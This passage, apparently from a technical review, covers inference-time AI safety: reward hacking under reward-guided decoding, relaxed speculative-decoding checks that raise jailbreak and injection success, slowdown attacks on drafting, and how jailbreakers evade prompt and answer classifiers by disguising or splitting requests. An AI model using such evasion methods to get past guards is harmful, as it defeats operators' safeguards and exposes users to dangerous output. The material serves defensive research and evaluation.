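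$$f'(n) = \int_0^1 r'(u)\, u^n\, (-\ln u)\, du$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $u^n(-\ln u)$ shifts towards the top ranks. If $r'$ is positive at low ranks and negative at high ones, the integral can change sign only once. A reward model that is reliable except at its highest scores fits this pattern, but an operator can't assume every prompt produces one so simple.

### Hedging, caps and pessimism

If true quality has a single peak as selection gets stronger, the obvious remedy is to stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both reward scores and true quality scores to find the selection strength at which true quality peaks. They also use a softer form of best-of-$n$ that picks an answer at random, favoring those with higher reward scores. In a simulation with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the reward model scored only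 the top 5% wrongly. Tuned soft selection gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-$n$ once there were about 50 answers to choose from.

Hedging relies on calibration, and the main experiments calibrate on ordinary prompts. An attacker can look for a prompt whose peak comes much earlier, or one for which any selection does harm. A strength that is right on average would then be too high for that prompt.

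Capping the reward limits the damage without any estimate of true quality. If rewards lie between 0 and $B$, an exponential tilt can change the relative probability of two answers by a factor of at most $e^{B/\beta}$. At strength 2, that factor is about 22,000 for a cap of 5 and about 55 for a cap of 2. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, both caps lowered the reward but produced better answers than uncapped ARGS at high strengths. With the cap of 2, reward hacking did not appear. The cap also limits the guide when it is right. If a jailbreak has made a harmful answer 1,000 times as likely as a refusal, a guide that can shift the odds by a factor of at most 55 will leave the harmful answer more likely.

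Wang and colleagues therefore look for the best use of a given cap. Their rule gives the full reward to every response above a threshold that depends on the prompt, and nothing to the rest. In practice they use a smooth version of it. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers at least as good as those from ordinary reward-guided decoding about two thirds of the time. Random noise in the rewards hardly affected the method, but this is little evidence that it would resist an attacker who searches for text that the reward model overrates. The paper reports no such attack.

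Pessimism lowers the score of answers that the reward model is unlikely to judge accurately. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike the training data, and the system subtracts a penalty proportional to the error. On grade-school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-$n$ fell from a peak accuracy of 79.3% to 71.5% with 512 answers. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

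On a harder set of general reasoning problems, far from the network's training data, accuracy with the reward model alone fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy was 11.0% with the penalty added and 22.1% with the penalty alone. So pessimism can reduce the harm from a bad guide without making the guide worth following. These tests measured reasoning and involved no attacker. A jailbreak prompt may be so unusual that refusals and harmful answers both receive a large penalty, which would then not separate them. The penalty would also miss a harmful answer written in an entirely typical style.

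### Going back when a guard objects

A system can also leave the guide off until something looks wrong. In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) first measured the effect of leaving it on. They steered Qwen2.5-7B away from an uncensored model by subtracting that model's logits at every token. At full strength, harmful responses fell from 12.3% to 6.6%, but among responses that had needed no correction, the share that a judge preferred to GPT-4o's answers fell from 64.5% to almost zero.

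CARE hides the model's latest 40 tokens from the user while a guard checks the text every 20 tokens. If the guard flags the text, the system deletes the hidden tokens, returns the model to its earlier state and generates the passage again with a guide switched on, up to five times. Used this way, the same subtraction lowered harmful responses to 4.6% and kept overall quality at 49.6%. In a different correction, the model writes a short criticism of its own answer and then continues with that criticism in its context. This did slightly better, with harmful responses at 4.5% and quality at 56.0%. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier rollback method, RAIN, in which the model evaluates its own output and rewinds.

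Rollback reduces the damage from following a guide too far, because most harmless answers never activate the guide. But protection then depends on the guard, because if a prompt fools it, the guide never switches on, however strong the guide is. The self-criticism should at least make each retry less likely to produce harmful text that the guard misses. The main results come from BeaverTails, a fixed set of test prompts, so they don't measure how CARE performs against a prompt written to fool its guard.

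The guard also has to flag a harmful answer in time. It reads the whole answer so far, but the system can take back only the last 40 tokens. If the guard flags the answer only after 100 tokens, the user has already seen the first 60.

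## When a small model drafts and a large one checks

CARE's guard checks the text at intervals, whereas in speculative decoding the large target model checks every token the small draft model proposes. Operators use speculative decoding for speed, but the check also determines whether an unsafe draft model can change what the user reads.

Drafting saves time because a large model takes about as long to score a short run of drafted tokens as to produce one token of its own, as Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) observed in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. Their 70-billion-parameter model wrote 2 to 2.5 times as fast with a draft model attached. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, had already reported a two- to threefold speedup with identical outputs.

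### Why a strict check cancels the draft model's influence

Since the strict check accepts a drafted token with probability $\min(1, q(x)/p(x))$, where $p$ is the draft model's distribution and $q$ the target's, the chance that the draft model proposes $x$ and the system accepts it is

$$p(x)\,\min\left(1, \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right) = \min\left(p(x), q(x)\right)$$

After a rejection, the system draws a replacement in proportion to the shortfall $\max(q(x)-p(x), 0)$. Both distributions add up to one, so the shortfalls have the same total as the surpluses $\max(p(x)-q(x), 0)$. That total is also the chance of a rejection. Replacements therefore add exactly $\max(q(x)-p(x), 0)$ to the probability of $x$, and

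$$\min\left(p(x), q(x)\right) + \max\left(q(x)-p(x), 0\right) = q(x)$$

The draft model's probabilities cancel out, so they don't affect the distribution of the final output. Chen and colleagues note that this guarantee holds "within hardware numerics", meaning apart from rounding errors. It ensures only that the output follows the target model's distribution, so a jailbreak that works on the target alone still works with drafting switched on.

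The last column of the table shows the effect of a looser check in the earlier two-opening example, where the target complies with probability 0.1 and the draft model with probability 0.8. In this column, the operator adds 0.3 to the acceptance probability to speed up generation.

| | Strict check | 0.3 added |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting a drafted compliance | 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 | 0.425 |
| Replies that start by complying | 0.8 × 0.125 = **0.10** | 0.8 × 0.425 = **0.34** |
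| Refusals drafted and accepted | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Refusals substituted after a rejection | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Share of drafts accepted | 0.30 | 0.54 |

The relaxed check accepts more drafts and more than triples the rate of compliance. More safety training for the target would hardly help. If it cut the target's compliance rate to 0.001, the overall rate would be 0.001 under the strict check but still 0.241 under the relaxed one. The allowance of 0.3 applies to every compliant draft, however low a probability the target assigns it, so the overall rate can't fall below 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. That floor depends on the draft model's behaviour, and operators usually choose draft models for speed.

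### Six relaxed rules under attack

Relaxed checks are an active area of research because strict ones reject many drafts that would have been good enough. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, proposes an allowance like the 0.3 above, but adjusted to the target's uncertainty. Researchers usually judge such rules by speed and scores on ordinary tasks.

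In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested how relaxing the check affects security. They tried six relaxed rules on two main pairs of models, Qwen3 8B with a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model and Llama 3.1 8B with a 1-billion-parameter one. The security tests were 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model has to process. The utility tests were 164 programming problems and 200 arithmetic word problems.

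The draft models were far less safe than their targets. On its own, the small Qwen model resisted 19.5% of the jailbreaks and the large one 89.5%. The small Llama resisted 10.5% and the large one 91.5%. To compare tasks with such different scores, the researchers calculated a retention rate:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{score with drafting} - \text{draft model's score}}{\text{target's score} - \text{draft model's score}}$$

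A retention of 0 means the combined system does no better than the draft model, and 1 means it matches the target. The table gives each rule's average over settings from cautious to aggressive.

| Rule | What it lets through | Jailbreaks (Qwen / Llama) | Arithmetic (Qwen / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LossySD | Any draft, with an added allowance | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 0.88 |
| BiLD | Confident drafts that the target doesn't find too improbable | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
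| SpecCascade | Drafts that pass a check against a substitute distribution, which relies partly on the draft model | 0.57 / 0.65 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
| FSD | Drafts at positions where the two distributions are similar | 0.93 / 0.61 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
| FLy | Some mismatches where the target is uncertain | 0.83 / 0.75 | 0.95 / 0.92 |
| MARS | The target's second choice, if it scores close to the first | 0.99 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

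With both model pairs, every rule retained less on jailbreaks than on arithmetic. Averaged over all six rules, the Qwen pair retained about 0.74 on the two security tests and 0.90 on the two utility tests, while the Llama pair retained 0.72 and 0.87. MARS did best, probably because it rejects a compliant draft whenever the target's refusal token has a clear lead.

Converting the retention rates back to success rates shows how large the losses are. For Qwen, the relaxed rules on average raised the jailbreak success rate from 10.5% to about 26%, while arithmetic accuracy fell by only three percentage points. For Llama, jailbreak success rose from 8.5% to about 34%. These averages depend on how many aggressive settings were included, and an operator with a cautious setting would lose less.

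As Zhang and colleagues loosened the rules for accepting drafted tokens, security often began to fall once the system accepted about 30% of them. For several rules, the utility scores stayed near their starting level until the system accepted about 70%. An operator who loosens the check until the coding or arithmetic score drops would therefore stop well after security began to fall.

Relaxing the check would also gain the operator little speed on ordinary work. With the strict check, the Qwen pair solved arithmetic problems 1.81 times as fast as the target model alone, and the relaxed rules raised that only to 1.82. In programming, the speed-up rose from 1.65 to 1.76. It rose much more on jailbreaks, from 1.05 to 1.54, because a strict check rejects most of what the draft model proposes on those prompts. So, at least for these pairs, relaxing the check saved time mainly on the prompts where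 the check was needed.

### Strict checks for the first few tokens

Zhang and colleagues also explain why security suffers more. Let $D_t$ be the total variation distance between the relaxed system's distribution at position $t$ and the target's own. Let $I_t$ be the task's sensitivity at that position: the largest difference that the choice of this one token can make to the expected final score, if the target writes everything after it. For any score between 0 and 1,

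$$\left|\,\text{expected score}_{\text{relaxed}} - \text{expected score}_{\text{strict}}\right| \;\le\; \sum_t D_t\, I_t$$

The proof starts with a system that checks every position strictly, then relaxes the checks one position at a time. Relaxing position $t$ shifts that token's distribution by at most $D_t$, which changes the expected score by at most $D_t I_t$. Adding up these changes gives the bound.

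In the two-opening example, the relaxed check moves the first token's distribution by 0.34 − 0.10 = 0.24. Suppose a compliant opening leads to a harmful answer 95% of the time and a refusal leads to one 5% of the time. The sensitivity is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the first position can add up to 0.24 × 0.9 = 0.216 to the rate of harmful answers. A later position with the same deviation but a sensitivity of 0.02 can add at most about 0.005.

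The bound is loose for long answers. If 500 positions each have a deviation of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 0.04, the sum is 1, which rules nothing out. The bound is mainly useful for showing where a strict check would help most.

To find those positions, the researchers took several likely tokens at a given position, had the target finish the answer many times from each, and compared the average scores. Sensitivity was concentrated in the first few tokens on the security tests, but was spread more evenly on arithmetic and programming, because a wrong step anywhere can spoil a solution. The deviation was also largest at the start, so both factors in the bound are high at the beginning of a reply to an attack.

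Their defence, SecureSD, applies the strict check to the first $L$ tokens of the answer and the relaxed rule to the rest. The table shows average retention on the security tests, calculated by adding the gains to the starting values.

| Tokens checked strictly | Qwen, jailbreaks | Qwen, injections | Llama, jailbreaks | Llama, injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 1 (default) | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
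| 4 | 1.06 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 1.07 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.89 |

One strict token brought Qwen back to the target's level on jailbreaks but did almost nothing for Llama, where about 31% of jailbreaks still succeeded. With four strict tokens, Llama's rate fell to about 8%, the same as the target's. According to the paper's summary, SecureSD cuts attack success by "up to 92.4%", but that is the best case, and an operator using the default setting for a Llama model would get a much smaller reduction. Since even eight strict tokens reduced the speed-up by only about 0.05, there is little reason to use only one. Zhang and colleagues recommend a larger number when the operator has no data to tune it.

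The defence also helped with larger targets. For Llama 3.3 70B, retention on prompt injections rose from 0.51 to 0.96, and the system stayed more than three times as fast as the target alone. Retention on jailbreaks rose less, from 0.57 to 0.69.

An attacker who knows about SecureSD could try to delay the harmful part until the strict checks have ended. The researchers tested this with 200 prompt injections that told the model to repeat the original question first, and strictly checked the first 12 tokens. With SecureSD, the Qwen system resisted 60.5% of the attacks, compared with 41.5% without it and 62.5% for the target alone. The researchers say an opening the target would have written makes the draft model disagree with the target more often later, so the relaxed rule accepts fewer of the draft model's tokens.

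This is encouraging, but it covers only one way of delaying the harm, and only for injections. With an additive allowance of 0.3, the system would still accept three in ten of the drafted tokens to which the target assigns almost no probability. None of the experiments used prompts built to make the draft model comply as strongly as possible. Such prompts would be the natural attack on a relaxed check, because the draft model's compliance sets a minimum for the whole system's compliance.

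### A draft model with reversed preferences

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, by the independent researcher Sahil Kadadekar (June 2026), seems to point the other way. Kadadekar trained a small Llama model on human preference data with the labels swapped, so that it learned to prefer the answers people had rejected. When run by itself, the model refused only 2% of harmful requests, down from 93%. Kadadekar then used it as the draft model for an unmodified Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. All 4,006 outputs were identical, byte for byte, to those produced with the ordinary draft model.

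The wider study used three small pairs of Llama and Qwen models in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. It tested the strict check and a relaxed one called typical acceptance, which accepts a draft token if the target finds it probable enough. Kadadekar judged the results with a screen that compares the target alone with the combined system on the same prompts. It has three criteria:

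- *Effect size.* For refusal rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, the difference $|2\arcsin\sqrt{r_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{r_2}|$, known as Cohen's h, must be below 0.1. This scale gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. Rates of 79% and 78% differ by 0.024, the largest value found for plain harmful requests.
- *Equivalence.* An ordinary significance test can miss a difference simply because the sample is small. This criterion therefore reverses the burden of proof: two tests have to rule out a rise of three percentage points or more and a fall of three points or more.
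- *Identical text.* At temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token, the outputs should match byte for byte. A match of at least 99.5% earns a "strong" rating. A lower match earns a "moderate" one if the system meets the other two criteria.

With the strict check, 90.7% of 2,859 outputs matched those the target model produced alone. Kadadekar attributes the mismatches to rounding, and only ten of them changed how an automatic classifier scored the answer's safety.

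The statistical criteria are weaker evidence than the matching outputs. For each pair of models, the study could reliably detect only changes of 7.4 to 8.3 points, or about 4.3 points after pooling several runs. It could have missed a rise in harmful answers from 2% to 7%. Two of the pairs refused 97% to 98% of the plain harmful requests, which left almost no room to measure an improvement. Kadadekar also set the 0.1 cutoff after seeing the data, and advises others to use 0.2 until someone calibrates the cutoff on separate data.

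At least one reported pass looks wrong. The score on jailbreak prompts moved by 2.7 points after a change of number format, and the study reports this as proof that the true change is below 3 points. Proving that would take nearly 8,000 prompts even with perfectly paired data, but the run had only 4,006 samples across all tasks.

### Why the two studies disagree

The difference comes mostly from the acceptance rules. Temperature can't explain it, because Zhang and colleagues also used temperature zero by default. At temperature zero, the target's top token effectively has probability 1 and every other token 0, so the strict check accepts a draft token only if it is the target's top token. Typical acceptance becomes nearly the same test, since no other token is probable enough to pass. An unsafe draft model therefore can't affect the text under either rule, and Kadadekar presents the identical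 outputs as confirmation that the software works as the theory predicts.

Even at temperature zero, several of the rules Zhang and colleagues tested can accept a draft token that isn't the target's first choice. MARS can accept the target's second choice. A rule with an additive allowance of 0.3 accepts a mismatched token three times in ten, even if the target's probability for it is zero.

The acceptance rate differs for the same reason. In Kadadekar's tests, it could rise only if the two models agreed more often. Zhang and colleagues raised it by loosening the acceptance rule, so the system also accepted tokens on which the models disagreed.

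Low statistical power isn't the main reason Kadadekar found nothing. Average losses on jailbreaks in the later study were about 15 points for Qwen and 26 for Llama, well above the 7 to 8 points Kadadekar could detect. Power matters for mildly relaxed rules, whose losses may be only a few points. Such a rule could pass the screen even though an attacker with many tries would benefit from it.

One result in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues fits neither study's theory. The strict check should have given a retention of 1 everywhere, apart from rounding, but on jailbreaks it gave 1.02 for Qwen and 0.91 for Llama. The Llama figure means that about 15 more attacks out of 200 succeeded than against the target alone. The paper doesn't explain this. Rounding or a software flaw may be responsible, and the same cause may account for some of the loss blamed on relaxed rules. So it is worth running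 the same prompts with drafting on and off, even if the operator says the check is strict.

### Prompts that slow the system down

Under a strict check, disagreement between the models only slows generation, but it can slow it a lot. Suppose the draft model proposes five tokens at a time and each has a 90% chance of passing if the ones before it passed. One run of the target then produces 4.7 tokens on average, including one that the target supplies itself. If the chance falls to 50%, the average falls to 2.0, so the target has to run more than twice as often to produce the same amount of text.

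An attacker can make the large model reject more drafts by adding a short string to the prompt, or to a web page or article that a service will process. Three groups built such attacks in 2026, each finding its strings through a search that required access to the large model's weights. The attacker aims to raise the operator's costs, ideally while keeping the answers good enough that nobody notices.

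*Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of an attack that slows the models down while the answers stay good. The attack targeted a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model paired with a half-billion-parameter draft model. On arithmetic word problems, the average time per answer rose 62%, from 26.1 to 42.3 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 80.2%. With two more advanced checking methods, the time rose by about 65% and accuracy did not change.

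The same string did much more damage on tasks for which the researchers had not optimised it. Programming took 142% longer, and the share of problems solved fell from 82.9% to 68.3%. The system wrote only 31% fewer tokens per second, so most of the extra time came from longer answers, which must have grown by roughly two thirds. News summaries took 30% longer, and their score on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries fell from 0.227 to 0.048, so they were close to useless.

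*Mistletoe* reports that the average speed-up from drafting fell by 48% to 52% on three benchmarks. These timings are hard to interpret because, for some systems, the reported speed-up before the attack exceeded the number of tokens produced per run of the target, which shouldn't be possible if both measurements use equally efficient software. The number of tokens per run, a more direct measure, fell by only 27% to 29%. The paper also says that the attack preserves output quality, yet in its own breakdown of the method, the perplexity of the answers rose from 2.5 to 49.2, making the text improbable enough that it might well attract attention.

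*Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) tested a more realistic attacker, who prepares one string per task and places it inside the content the application reads. The tests covered seven drafting methods with Vicuna, an older open model. The stronger attack cut the average speed-up by 12% in programming, 18% in arithmetic and 37% in summarisation. In the worst case, the target ran 3.2 times as often per token. When the system sampled tokens at random, some attacks made drafting slower than using the target alone.

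Answer quality usually fell along with the speed. Jones and colleagues then added a penalty for changing the target's output. With the penalty at its highest setting, most of the attacks regained 70% to 93% of the lost accuracy but lost 66% to 95% of their effect on drafting. When Wang and colleagues used a similar penalty, their attack kept about two thirds of the extra time.

The type of draft model may explain this difference. In many of the systems that Jones and colleagues attacked, drafting relies on the target's own internal states, so it is hard to mislead the drafting without also changing the target. The main experiment by Wang and colleagues used a separate draft model, which reads the added string itself and can go wrong while the target works normally. The one exception that Jones and colleagues found also had a separate draft model, and the attack still reduced the number of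 accepted tokens by 12% to 16% however strong the penalty was.

These attacks are less dangerous than a jailbreak. Jones and colleagues point out that an attacker can at most cancel the speed-up and add the overhead of the wasted drafts. The strings worked poorly on other targets, even within the Vicuna family, so attacks on closed models look unlikely to succeed for now. Both groups warn that one slow request could delay other users' requests on the same hardware, but neither measured this.

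### Detecting and limiting the slowdown

Filters that look for improbable text in the prompt are only a partial defense. Wang and colleagues note that a short string hardly changes the average perplexity of a long prompt, and that checking each part separately takes more computation and causes false alarms. Jones and colleagues point out that an attacker could search for strings that read more naturally. Checking the model's answers doesn't help against attacks that leave those answers good.

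The acceptance rate is a more direct signal, and the system can record it as it runs. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing it with the usual rate for similar prompts and switching drafting off when it drops sharply. The prompts have to be similar because the rate varies a lot even without an attack. Their system accepted about 6.0 tokens per block on arithmetic but only 2.5 on news summaries. The first attacked request would still be slow, but later ones would be no slower than ordinary generation. None of the three papers tested this defence. *SpecGuard* (2026) monitors the same disagreement signal for signs of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the target.

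Under a strict check, switching drafting off is safe because the target alone produces the same distribution of answers. Loosening the check to save time would be a worse response, because it would give the draft model more influence over the text and could turn refusals into harmful answers. This risk remains even though the attacks by Jones and colleagues were less effective against systems that combined random sampling with typical acceptance, a looser rule that rejects fewer drafts.

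## When a guard reads a text differently from the model it protects

To get past a guard, an attacker needs a text that the guard scores as harmless but that still gets a harmful answer from the model. The guard and the model can read the same text differently because the guard receives only part of the conversation, has much less computing power than the model, or was trained on nothing similar.

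### Separate guards for prompts and answers

A guard that reads only a model's answer can't tell whether "Yes, but use half as much and keep it cool" comes from a conversation about bread dough or one about explosives.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system with this weakness. One guard reads prompts and another reads answers, and Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples. In a public challenge, 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations with the system. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, four teams passed all eight levels, and one of them used a universal jailbreak, which is a single strategy that works on most questions in a field.

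*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported that in further tests by Anthropic, some attacks got past the prompt guard by scattering a harmful request among harmless material. Others got past the answer guard by having the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that the harm was visible only when the answer was read alongside the prompt.

Such disguises also make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but it answered only 49% correctly under one attack of this kind and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks worries Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's ability even less.

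The proposed remedy is an exchange classifier, a single guard that scores the prompt, then scores the answer as the model writes it, using the prompt as context. In a comparison with the separate guards, paid testers sought answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate guards and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

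The rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate guards and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since earlier work found that the classifiers largely determine the whole system's robustness. The exchange classifier also took longer to beat. Four universal jailbreaks beat the separate guards on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work, while only one beat the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

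Letting a guard read the prompt as well as the answer gives it more information, but it also lets the attacker write part of the guard's input. McKenzie and colleagues hid the prompt from their answer guards because a prompt that fools the first guard might also fool a second one that reads it. The test results favour reading both, at least against the attacks that the testers tried. An operator could also run an answer-only guard next to the exchange classifier, an option that Cunningham and colleagues mention but did not test.

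Even a whole exchange may give the guard too little context. If an attacker splits a request between a prompt and a schema, or between two conversations, the guard needs to see all the pieces. A guard also can't catch anything in traffic that never reaches it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

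### Making a thorough guard affordable

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the separate guards, since a larger model had to read every answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a cascade, in which a small classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the traffic, to a classifier three times its size. The small classifier can wrongly flag harmless exchanges fairly often without causing refusals, because it only escalates them.

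A cascade blocks only what both stages flag. If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second flags 95% of those, the system stops about 90%. The researchers therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Running cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100% | 0.073% |
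| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The two-stage cascade matched the exchange classifier's vulnerability rate, and none of the paid testers found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered in comparable detail. According to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The number of vulnerabilities found per query therefore depends on the testers as well as the guard.

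### Reading the model's internal state

In the last system in the table, the first stage is a linear probe. Like the probe in Any-Depth Alignment, it uses numbers that the guarded model has already computed, so it adds almost no cost. At each token $t$, it estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful as

$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the model's internal state across all its layers, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. An outside guard interprets the prompt separately from the model, whereas the probe starts from the internal state that the model uses to write its answer. The probe and the model should therefore be less likely to interpret a text differently.

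Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is awkward because each training label applies to a whole exchange. If two conversations open with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each position by $e^{z_t}$, where $z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Training therefore penalises the probe very little for calling the opening harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm.

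About 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts succeeded against the probe. The probe beat the cascade's small classifier and nearly matched the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's worked better than averaging the scores of two outside classifiers. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so in this case their disagreement helps the defender. The test was easier than a live one because the recorded attackers were not trying to fool the probe.

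In the complete system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the final score combines both components:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system blocks an answer when this combined score is above zero. If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −1, the combined score is 0.65 and the system blocks the answer. If an attack pushes the classifier's score down to −4, the combined score is −0.7 and the answer gets through, even though the probe still flags it. One very wrong score can outweigh a correct one, and the same can happen when a guide's logits are added to a model's.

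Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of their systems, and its rate of high-risk vulnerabilities is the lowest in the table. But with a single finding, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the rates of the three other systems. The evidence that this system uses less computation is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust.

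The paper's summary also slightly overstates the improvement in refusals. It compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for Anthropic's original classifiers, but the researchers' own version of the separate guards refused only 0.073%. Small differences in this rate matter because genuine attacks are rare. If one exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt to build a weapon, a guard that refuses 0.05% of traffic blocks 500 exchanges per million, of which at most ten are real attempts. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep thresholds high, which helps attackers.

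### Why a faster filter can't catch everything

Operators want guards to use much less compute than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can leave a gap that training cannot close.

Suppose $G$ is a varied source of harmless prompts, and a prompt filter has to accept nearly everything from $G$, since otherwise it could simply block every prompt. Ball and colleagues show that there is then a source $G'$ of adversarial prompts, and a language model $M'$ that answers those prompts harmfully, such that no filter running much faster than $M'$ can tell the two sources apart. For every such filter $F$,

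$$\left|\Pr_{x\sim G}\left[F \text{ accepts } x\right] - \Pr_{x\sim G'}\left[F \text{ accepts } x\right]\right| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small. A filter that accepts 99.9% of the harmless prompts will also accept about 99.9% of the adversarial ones.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a long computation to solve, and using more computers in parallel doesn't help. In the best-known kind, the solver has to find the remainder when $a^{2^t}$ is divided by a large number $N$. This takes $t$ squarings in sequence, but someone who knows the prime factors of $N$ can take a shortcut. With $a = 2$, $t = 10$ and $N = 77$, the solver needs ten squarings. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can replace the exponent $2^{10} = 1024$ with its remainder on division by 6 × 10, which is 4. The answer is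 $2^4 = 16$. Real puzzles use an $N$ too large to factor in a reasonable time. Cryptographers believe solvers have no general shortcut, but they have not proved it.

In the proof, the adversarial prompt hides a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle. Ball and colleagues construct $M'$ so that it solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter without the time to solve the puzzle can't even detect that the prompt contains an instruction.

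The researchers designed the model for the proof, and they acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. The result shows that fast prompt filters can't protect some models, but it leaves open whether any existing model is one of them. The researchers argue that flaws which once looked artificial have later caused real damage, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. That precedent is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make this flaw likely in an ordinary model.

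A more realistic danger is a model that someone has tampered with. Ball and colleagues prove that if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even filters with far more time fail. This version of the result needs a weaker assumption than time-lock puzzles. It matters more to an operator who puts a guard around a model of unknown origin than to one who trained the model in-house.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* documents failures of deployed safeguards in 2026 for two of four frontier models, but such failures can have many causes besides a shortage of computing power.

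### Checking the answer instead

The natural response to the theorem is to check the output. $M'$ has solved the puzzle by the time it answers, so a guard can read the harmful text. Ball and colleagues agree that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to judge.

A separate theorem applies even when the filter has more time to run than the model. For every model, there is a second model with a similar running time, and a standard of harm, such that the second model's outputs count as harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. The paper's informal example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain kinds of client. Each line may look reasonable, and the harm appears only when someone carries out the plan.

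The reply is fairly strong for instructions that an expert would recognise as dangerous, and weak for advice whose harm depends on later events. It is in between for disguised answers, because the guard has to undo the disguise first. This is easier for the exchange classifier, which also receives the prompt.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model. The theorem doesn't rule out a good probe, because a probe reads the model's internal state after the model has done its own computation. However, the theorem doesn't show that a good probe exists. A cascade of outside classifiers only partly avoids the problem, because the guard that uses more compute examines only what the one that uses less escalates.

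### Guards on unfamiliar prompts

Guards also learn from examples and may do badly on requests unlike those examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available guards on 1,445 prompts. Most came from public collections, but Young wrote 145 for the study, many framed as ordinary business or research requests. The best guard overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

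Young reports that all the models did substantially worse on the new prompts. That is misleading for some of them, because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that lets nearly everything through therefore scores much higher on the public set, even if it detects harm equally well on both. Young's totals let us separate out the harmful prompts. The last two columns give ranges that allow for any result on the ten harmless new prompts.

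| Guard | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
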